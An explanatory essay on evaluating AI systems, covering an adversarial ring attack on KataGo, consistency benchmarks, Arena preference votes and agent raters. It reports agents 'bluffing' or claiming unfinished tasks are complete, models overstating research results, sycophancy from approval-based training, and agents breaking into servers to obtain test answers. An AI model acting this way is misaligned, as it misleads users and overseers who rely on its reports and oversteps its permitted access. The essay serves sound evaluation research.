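Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions. They call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. None of the defended programs met this standard. A person can explain to a novice how to avoid the ring attack, and the explanation also works for its variants. The defended programs had trained on many examples but still failed when the ring's size or contents changed.

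These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat. They also show why a list of known failures becomes a poor test once developers have trained on it. An evaluator who replayed only the original attack would have concluded that the weakness was gone.

### Sixteen right answers

Each game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so an attacker can learn from the results. Most uses of a language model provide no such score, but testers can ask an easy question many times in slightly different forms and check whether the model ever gets it wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built on this idea. One of its 544 prompts shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

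The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, a total of 16 right answers without web search or code.

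The models answered each prompt six times, so there are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers. The usual estimate averages over all 15. If Kelly and colleagues used it, a model with one wrong answer among the 24 for a family would get only a third of the credit for that family, because the wrong answer appears in 10 of the 15 picks.

The five best of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, and they solved every family when one success in four tries was enough. But their average consistency score was 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4 percent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent, and the weakest model scored 18.6 percent.

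Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8 percent. If each of its answers had the same independent chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row right about 70 percent of the time. If it always failed certain families and never failed the others, its consistency score would equal its single-try accuracy. Its actual consistency score was 92.4 percent, between these extremes, so its errors are fairly concentrated. Like the order-sensitive detector in chess, the score depends on how errors are arranged as well as how many there are.

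Users can work around concentrated errors more easily if they know where the errors occur. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 73 percent of wrong answers came from visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31 percent, and miscounted objects for 23 percent. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Users should therefore be more careful when they need a reliable count of objects in a photograph than when they need a sum.

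Rewording a question can also expose a weakness. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The study attributes much of the drop to the original questions being in the models' training data. That probably explains part of it, but rewording can also make a question harder.

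Repeating a question helps find occasional errors, but some failures happen every time. *BrainBench* (2026) put 100 commonsense questions to eight models from two developers. All eight answered 10 of the questions correctly every time, but no model ever answered any of three others correctly. Checking an answer to one of those three by asking again, or by asking another of the eight models, would never have produced the correct answer.

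### Exams that assume human mistakes

A driving examiner watches a candidate for perhaps half an hour before deciding whether they may drive anywhere in the country. This works because people who have some abilities tend to have related ones. Any short exam depends on a similar assumption about how people learn and what they get wrong.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) makes this assumption explicit. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let $F_h$ be the set of all ways people interpret it, rightly or wrongly. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone set if every $f$ in $F_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ equals $f^*$. So any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly understands the concept.

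For example, suppose people misunderstand rounding to the nearest whole number in only two ways, by always rounding down or always rounding up. An exam with two questions can then catch both mistakes, because someone who always rounds down will get 2.7 wrong and someone who always rounds up will get 2.3 wrong. A machine that rounds correctly except when a number begins with 9 would pass this exam but get 9.2 wrong. We could add 9.2 to the exam, but without knowing how machines go wrong, we would have no reason to choose it.

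Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the story about the Russian statesman Grigory Potemkin. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept elsewhere in a way no person would. An exam made for people is therefore valid for a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

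Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models can define a concept but fail to use it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the definition of each concept as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When they had given a correct definition, their failure rate in using the concept was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing them, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognized that it did not rhyme.

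The argument about exams seems sound, but these figures support it less than they appear to. The study reports failure rates only for models, and a student who can define a literary technique may also use it badly. If many people do this, the definition isn't a keystone for people either. The experiment would be more convincing if people who had given correct definitions also did the same exercises. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so today's models may fail less often.

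### What people expect after one right answer

People make a similar inference when they decide what to use a model for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people conclude about other questions after seeing a model get one right or wrong. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks and found that people generalize in consistent ways that software can predict. However, the models did not succeed and fail where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

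A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a better model can lead to worse results. Suppose a wrong answer loses 19 times as much money as a right one earns, so a model is worth using only where it is right more than 95 percent of the time. Users trust a weak model with only 20 simple kinds of task, and it gets 98 percent right. A stronger model impresses them, so they give it those tasks and 60 harder ones. It gets 99 percent of the simple tasks right and 91 percent of the harder ones, which averages 93 percent. Users lose money with the stronger model, even though it does better than the weak one on the simple tasks.

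The users in this example could avoid the loss if they knew where the stronger model was reliable. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether users can know this at least for easy questions. They compared older and newer models on questions that people find more or less difficult. Models did better on questions that were easier for people, but even the newer models had no level of difficulty at which users could count on either getting a right answer or spotting the errors.

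Part of the problem was that the newer models declined to answer less often, though the paper's title can suggest that they simply knew less. The data researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner told Science Media Centre Spain that they tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question. Schellaert, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, doubted that users could correct this, because they rely on models too much and overlook errors at every level of difficulty.

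Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in models the paper had not covered, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted in late 2024, but not how common it was. *Humanity's First Exam* is a more recent check. Its questions were different, so we can't measure the improvement directly, but even the best model in November 2026 did not answer every easy question reliably.

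### Contrived questions and human mistakes

A fair objection is that these tests measure how hard researchers looked for failures. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. So a score of 85.8 percent means failure on about one in seven families of questions in the test, but the failure rate on ordinary easy questions could be far lower.

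Researchers do the same with difficult questions. According to an essay from the University of Sydney (2026), Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, excluded any question that a leading AI model could already answer. This explains why the first scores were so low.

But selecting questions doesn't create the failures, and whether they matter depends on how people use the system. An ordinary KataGo user may never face the ring attack. If the program were playing for money, opponents would learn the attack as soon as someone published it. Some people will also look for weaknesses in an AI system that handles payments or blocks intruders.

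People also fail some of these tests, and not every study measured how often.

| Test | How people did |
|---|---|
| Ring attack on KataGo | Amateurs beat the attacker |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | 90.8% on a single try |
| *An Exam for Active Observers* | 96.1% on average |
| *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* | Fairly low accuracy, with repeated errors |
| *BrainBench* | Not formally tested |
| Potemkin understanding | No failure rate for people |

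On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models did better than people on a single try. At least three of four human raters had answered each seed question correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8 percent. There seems to be no human consistency score. If people had a 90.8 percent chance of getting each of 16 answers right, independently of the others, they would get all 16 right 21 percent of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because people's errors are also concentrated. Still, nobody has shown that a person would beat Astra's 92.4 percent.

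*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people twice on the same everyday reasoning questions. Getting a question wrong the first time multiplied a person's odds of getting it wrong again by about 3.8, so inattention alone can't explain the errors. People and models also shared some mistakes, such as failing to answer on one question that soup would get colder. Where models misunderstand things in the same way as people, an exam made for people can work for models too.

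The comparison with people in Go is also incomplete. Amateurs beat an attacker that had trained against KataGo, but nobody has trained an attacker for as long against a particular person. A person who could never change how they played might well have an exploitable habit. The frozen copy of KataGo could not learn from its losses, but a person who lost a large ring of stones would probably be more careful in the next game.

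### Are the failures fading?

*Humanity's First Exam* used model failures to select its questions, but the selection rule also let in questions that models rarely missed. The high single-try scores therefore don't show how much models improved between spring and November. If each of the five models had a 5 percent chance of getting a question wrong on each try, there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one error in their 20 answers. The same models would then get 95 percent of such questions right on a retest without any improvement.

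Some visual failures were still severe in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 questions, such as how many separate loops are in a tangle. GPT-5.5 did best, with 9 right (10.6 percent), while Claude Fable 5 got 3.5 percent. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, and none scored below 94. Three is a small group, but the gap is far too large for the choice of people to explain.

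Few users need to count tangled loops, although people do ask models to read wiring diagrams and maps. The newer models that did best on *Humanity's First Exam* were not among the six, so they may have narrowed the gap. The six models also tended to succeed on different questions, so it is hard to predict what one model can do from another's right answers.

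## Preference votes on AI agents and what they miss

People who vote in preference evaluations usually aren't looking for failures. Arena, the best-known website for such votes, ranks systems on its public leaderboard using only votes cast while both systems are anonymous, according to its *FAQ*. Votes on AI agents are harder to interpret, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and the voter usually sees only the result.

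### How votes become ratings

The website first used the Elo system from chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that founded the site, announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry uses the same formula for the chance of winning, but it finds the ratings that make all the votes most probable. The order of the votes therefore doesn't affect the ratings, which suits AI models better than chess players because a fixed model doesn't improve between games.

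If an agent wins a share $w$ of the votes against a rival, we can solve that formula for its lead in rating points:

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Suppose an agent wins 60 percent of votes when it completes the task, which gives it a lead of about 70 Elo points. But in 5 percent of runs it fails silently, for example by reporting that it has updated every invoice when it skipped some. Assume that the rival never fails, that voters who notice a failure always choose the rival, and that voters who don't notice still choose the agent 60 percent of the time. If voters notice a share $h$ of the failures, the agent wins $0.6\,(1-0.05h)$ of the votes.

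| Failures that voters catch | Agent's share of votes | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 70 |
| 30% | 59.1% | 64 |
| All | 57.0% | 49 |

Voters who catch 30 percent of the agent's failures reduce its lead by 6 points, while voters who catch all of them would reduce it by 21. Better raters would fix that problem, but the agent would still lead by 49 points. This second problem comes from averaging votes that show which result won but not by how much. A run that deleted a client's files loses the agent one vote, the same as a run with a clumsy heading. The agent would have to fail in 17 percent of runs before voters who caught every failure rated it level with its rival, or in 56 percent if they caught only 30 percent of failures.

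Chance variation can easily hide differences of this size. An agent that wins 600 of 1,000 votes against one rival leads by 70 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 49 to 93. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard, though most models get more. Telling a true vote share of 59.1 percent from one of 60 percent would take about 23,000 votes.

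### Whether voters reward humanlike answers

The evidence suggests that a preference vote differs from an imitation test, because voters do not simply prefer whatever seems most human. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) paired answers by language models with real answers to the same questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They asked 100 people which answer in each pair seemed more human and which they would rather like or endorse.

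| How the model wrote its answer | Seemed more human than the real answer | Preferred to the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| With a real answer as an example | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| With a revision to remove excess explanation | 31.1% | 67.4% |

The direct answers seemed less human in 93.3 percent of pairs, but people still preferred them in most. The revised answers seemed human far more often, but people preferred them only slightly more often, and the confidence intervals for the two preference rates overlap. Each comparison had only about 134 pairs, and people judged humanness and preference on the same screen, so one judgment may have influenced the other. Nobody had to check whether the answer they preferred was true.

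People also seem to reward different qualities in different settings. On the three websites, higher-voted answers tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable wording and slightly less explicit reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to write for high engagement, the models instead added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. These are only associations, but they suggest that a single quality, such as seeming human, probably doesn't explain preferences everywhere.

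An answer can therefore win a preference vote even if it is obviously machine-made. Any kind of good impression can mislead someone who uses these votes to judge an AI system's competence, and an explanation that looks thorough may hide an error as effectively as a human tone does.

### Length, formatting and the best of ten

Arena's own researchers showed in 2024 that presentation affects its ratings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features such as length, headings, bold text and lists to the calculation. For length alone, the model becomes

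$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a system's strength, $L$ is the length of its answer, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The number $\gamma$ measures how much voters favor longer answers. The fraction compares lengths proportionally, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ much more than answers of 500 and 520.

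Length had the largest effect of the features Li and colleagues tested. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is imperfect because longer answers may also be better. It also can't account for errors that voters missed, so a wrong figure they overlook in a short answer doesn't lower the model's corrected rating.

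A developer can also improve its standing by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena had let a small group of developers do this privately, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. It counted 27 private variants from Meta. In its simulation, testing 10 variants raised the highest score by about 100 points.

LMArena, now called Arena, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that larger companies submit more variants because they develop more of them. It also pointed out that two scores in the study's example, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping confidence intervals and so might differ only by chance.

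That reply explains the difference between those two scores, but chance also makes the best of several scores misleading. The highest of 10 independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. The intervals in the reply, between 18 and 27 points either way, imply standard errors of about 9 to 14 points. If a developer submitted 10 identical models, the best score would be about 14 to 21 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. If the developer then releases the winning variant, it is releasing a model that voters do prefer, although they may prefer it for its manner.

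In one case, the public got a different model from the one on Arena. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version to its website.

The April 2026 policy still lets developers test several private variants. If a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes should correct for a lucky score, but they won't reveal errors voters can't see.

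### Failures that users don't report

Ordinary users might notice failures that voters on a comparison website miss, because they need the answer for something, but they often say nothing. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They concluded that something had gone wrong in 63 percent of them. In 79 percent of these failures the user gave no open sign of a problem, and in another 9 percent the signs were mixed. A company that monitored only complaints and corrections would therefore have missed most of these failures.

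Three language models first tagged details of each conversation, such as a user expressing frustration or the AI acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then read only a report of these tags and labeled whether the conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. When GPT-5.4 did the same, the two models agreed on 94 percent of their labels about failure, compared with 86 percent when they worked from the conversations themselves. The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks, because both models would tend to repeat any mistake in the report.

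In this study, a failure can also count as invisible even if the user noticed it. In 63 percent of the conversations the user wrote only one message, and someone who saw that the answer was useless and closed the window would count as having given no sign. Among longer conversations, 50 percent of failures were invisible. That figure is probably a better guide to what people overlook when they keep talking, though some of them may also have noticed a fault and not mentioned it.

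Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models had the same problem by having them answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, a large improvement even if the labels are imperfect. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that is weak evidence about users, because nobody was there to reply to the new answers.

Open complaints were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often see that a program doesn't run. In creative writing, the typical failure was a plausible answer to a slightly different request. Approval rates for different kinds of work therefore aren't comparable, because few complaints may mean either good answers or errors that are hard to see.

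### When approval becomes the training signal

Developers who train on users' reactions can make these problems worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

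The update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It had made several changes at once, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

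The case supports the concern behind the experiment by Wen and colleagues, that training on approval can reward persuasion over accuracy, without relying on their disputed training setup. But this failure was easy to discover because the flattery affected the model's general manner, and many people saw it within days. A model that gave one wrong dosage in every thousand answers, in a pleasant and confident tone, could keep its approval rating for much longer.

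Automatic evaluation that uses models to imitate voters could miss the same errors that voters miss. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists a method, introduced in July 2026, that ranks models using reward models based on millions of user preferences. Even a reward model that predicted every vote correctly would give high scores to the errors that voters approve.

### What people see of an agent's work

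Arena no longer relies on pairwise votes to rank agents. It assigns each session to a randomly chosen model and measures what happens, so the comparison is fair because no model gets the easier users. Arena's first agent leaderboard combined five signals. Three came from users: whether they marked the task a success, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted the agent's corrections. The other two, from the software, were how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

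These signals cover far more than a vote does, but all five can miss a silent failure. A user may approve a spreadsheet with a missing row, and the commands that produced it may have run without an error. In one week people gave the agents 160,480 tasks, and the agents wrote roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session, which few people are likely to read before they click "approve".

Arena says an agent is "bluffing" when it leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete. It found bluffing rarer than openly incomplete work but more consequential. In October 2026 it introduced a separate index of agents' reliability, which counts unauthorized actions, statements falsely attributed to the user, and what Arena calls "deceptive completion", or claiming that a task is finished when it isn't. The index improves on approval alone because it compares the agent's claims with what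 happened.

An agent's write-up can also mislead when the work is honest but poor. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models had tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a rater who read only those would have rated the research too highly.

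### Following the run step by step

The obvious remedy is to examine the whole run, but that takes a lot of work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people label every step that agents took in 305 computer tasks, such as editing files across several programs. The annotators recorded which subgoal each step was for, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress toward it or completed it. They produced 67,264 labels in over 5,000 person-hours, or more than 16 hours per task including review. Independent annotators agreed closely, so the labels seem reliable.

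The step labels exposed behavior that a check of the final result would miss. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. The detour mainly wasted time, but on a live system, unnecessary actions could also change something the user cares about, and checking the final file would not reveal that change.

A model can do part of this labeling cheaply. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's largest model in that series, was right about whether a subgoal had been completed 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for an independent human reviewer. Rating all 305 tasks cost about $250, or roughly 80 cents each. But the model was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, marking only 5.1 percent of cases as impossible, while people marked 15.3 percent. This could be a serious weakness, since an agent might bluff when a request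 is impossible.

Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested model raters on failures that look like successes in *AgentHorizon*. They had people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one on a computer. They then swapped the recordings in each pair, so that each showed competent work that didn't match the instruction. In one example, the instruction asks for a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolors and exports it as requested.

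On the harder tasks, the best model rater reached 80.9 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on good runs and its accuracy on bad runs. We can learn more by treating a bad run as the signal and calculating $d'$ and $c$ for two of the leading raters.

| Model rater | Bad runs rejected | Good runs rejected | Balanced accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, inspecting the recording with tools | 90.0% | 28.2% | 80.9% | 1.86 | −0.35 |
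| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the recording all at once | 61.5% | 6.2% | 77.6% | 1.83 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen are about equally good at telling good runs from bad ones, and the main difference is that GPT-5.5 rejects runs more readily. If each checked 1,000 runs, of which 50 were bad, GPT-5.5 would catch 45 of the bad runs and wrongly reject 268 good ones, while Qwen would catch 31 and wrongly reject 59. GPT-5.5 would be the better choice only if missing a bad run were at least 15 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, and even then Qwen might do as well if told to be stricter.

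These results probably make model raters look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Lù and colleagues chose the harder tasks for being difficult for three other models. On the easier tasks, the same two raters reached 92.6 and 96.0 percent. People also made all the recordings, so the test doesn't measure how well model raters detect mistakes that only an agent would make.

### Raters that operate the software

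A rater can learn a lot about a website or game by using it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent click, type and play through software that other agents had built. A model rater then received the screenshots and actions along with the code. In one comparison, this raised the rater's accuracy from 65.6 to 69.1 percent at predicting which of two websites a person had preferred. Even random clicking helped somewhat. But another model rater, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly with the extra evidence.

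Chi and colleagues measured correctness separately, because a website can look better and still not work. They listed requirements for 222 versions of games, such as the player being able to stand on a platform, and people verified whether each requirement was met. Using the game raised accuracy on these requirements from 77.0 to 81.6 percent. But 323 of the 412 requirements were broken, so if the reported figures are plain accuracy, a rater that always answered "broken" would have scored 78.4 percent. We would need the hit and false-alarm rates to know how good either method was.

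The benefit is clearer when an agent uses this feedback to repair the games. Within five attempts it fixed 75.5 percent of broken requirements, compared with 55.4 percent when it checked only the code. However, the list of broken requirements came from users' complaints, so the experiment doesn't show how much operating software helps with faults that users don't notice.

### When a longer account causes more suspicion

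Companies increasingly have one model check another's work, often giving the checker an account of the steps the other model took. *Beyond Accuracy* tested whether such an account makes the checker careless or more suspicious. It used 19 restaurant recommendations, each in a correct version and a version with a planted error. Five models saw the recommendation, customer reviews, and either no account or one of three increasingly detailed ones. The longest account included a claim to have double-checked the requirement that the wrong recommendation violated.

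The models rejected at least 99 percent of the wrong recommendations on average, whichever account they saw, and usually gave the right reason. But three of the five models rejected correct recommendations more often as the account became more detailed.

| Model rater | Correct answers rejected, no account | With the longest account | Longest account, reviews labeled by restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
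| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The last column points to one cause. In the main condition, the reviews didn't show which restaurant they described, and the judges gave this as the reason for about 60 percent of their false rejections. Labeling the reviews eliminated that complaint, but more detailed accounts still led these three models to reject more correct work. Some seemed to treat any claim they couldn't confirm as false. The two Claude Opus models changed little.

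Averaged over all five models, accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent between no account and the longest one, while $d'$ rose slightly from 2.42 to 2.68 and $c$ fell from −0.94 to −1.58. So the models were no worse at distinguishing correct recommendations from wrong ones, but they rejected recommendations on less evidence. By the study's calculation, a detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure assumes half the recommendations are wrong. If only 5 percent were, the ratio would have to be about 285.

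Despite this result, agents may still be able to deceive model raters. The review that revealed the error was always on the screen, so the checker never had to look for missing information. Only models did the task, and people might respond quite differently to a confident account.

### A better evaluation

Suppose a company wants to choose between two agents that prepare expense reports. It should ask employees which reports they prefer, because they have to use them, but it also needs to know whether the reports are correct.

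The company should start by checking outcomes without relying on the agent's summary. A script can compare the totals with the receipts, confirm that every file exists, and list anything else that changed on the computer. This would catch the agent that falsely claims to have saved a backup. Outcome checks can still miss improper methods. Wang and colleagues mention an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' servers to get the answers to a test. So the company should also examine the steps of a random sample of runs, and of every run that touched something outside the task.

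Where a script can't decide, raters have to, and planted errors show how far to trust them. The company could take reports it has verified, remove a receipt or change a currency in some of them, leave the agent's confident summary as it was, and mix them with unaltered reports. The raters' hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$ then give $d'$ and $c$. They also allow a correction to the failure rate that the raters report. If raters reject a share $R$ of ordinary reports, the estimated share of faulty ones is

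$$\hat{p} = \frac{R-F}{H-F}.$$

For example, raters with a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent might reject 13 percent of an agent's reports. The corrected estimate of the share of faulty reports is (0.13 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or 5 percent. Without the correction, the company would estimate 13 percent, or 3.5 percent if it investigated every rejected report and counted only the confirmed faults.

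Estimating $d'$ precisely takes a fair number of planted errors. With 50 altered and 50 unaltered reports, the 95 percent interval for these raters' $d'$ of 1.81 would run from about 1.2 to 2.4, and with 200 of each, from about 1.5 to 2.1. Because raters may miss more errors when errors are rare, planted errors should be about as common as real ones. If 5 percent of reports contain one, 50 errors require 1,000 reports.

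Each agent should also do the same tasks several times, as in the consistency tests for language models. Suppose an agent fails in 5 percent of runs, and the company gives it 100 tasks five times each. If the failures are random, about 23 tasks will fail at least once. If the same 5 tasks fail every time, the company can give tasks of that kind to a person.

Scores for manner and correctness should be kept separate, and preferably come from different people. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers' general impression of an answer influenced their judgments of its facts, and the same may happen with people who have just said which report they like. With separate scores, the company could see that one agent writes clearer reports and the other makes fewer errors, and decide how much weight to give clarity.

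Finally, the company should report severe failures separately. If an agent deleted financial records in 2 of 1,000 runs, the results should list both cases and give the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the deletion rate, about 0.7 percent. Those failures would barely change a rating based on votes. If the agent that wins 60 percent of votes lost every vote in 0.2 percent of runs, its rating lead would fall by less than one point.

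### Costs and objections

This evaluation takes much more time than a vote. If a person needs 15 minutes to check a report, 1,000 reports take 250 hours, and labeling every step of a single task can take many hours. A company can reduce the human work by running scripts on every run, using a model to rate the runs that scripts can't grade, and having people check the runs the model rejected and a random sample of those it approved. Without the random sample, nobody would learn which failures the model misses. These checks may not be worth the money for an agent that only suggests meeting titles.

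Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A subtle misunderstanding of the company's rules is harder to plant than a missing receipt, and agents may make mistakes that no tester would think of. The measured hit rate applies only to the kinds of error that the company planted. The company can add real failures to the collection, but it will still lack the ones that nobody noticed.

Votes and users' reactions have the advantage of covering requests that no tester would have invented. The person who asked may be the only one who knows that a polished report answers the wrong question. This is a good reason to keep collecting users' reactions and to ask them more specific questions, such as whether they had to correct the result later. A follow-up after a week would sometimes reveal errors the person could not see when they clicked "approve".

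For some tasks, such as designing a logo, writing a bedtime story or finding a kinder way to decline an invitation, there may be nothing to check beyond whether the person likes the result. A vote then measures success directly, and correcting it for length or formatting could remove something people value. Many other tasks combine taste with requirements. A restaurant owner may be the best judge of whether a new website looks inviting, but could easily approve one that loses one in ten bookings.
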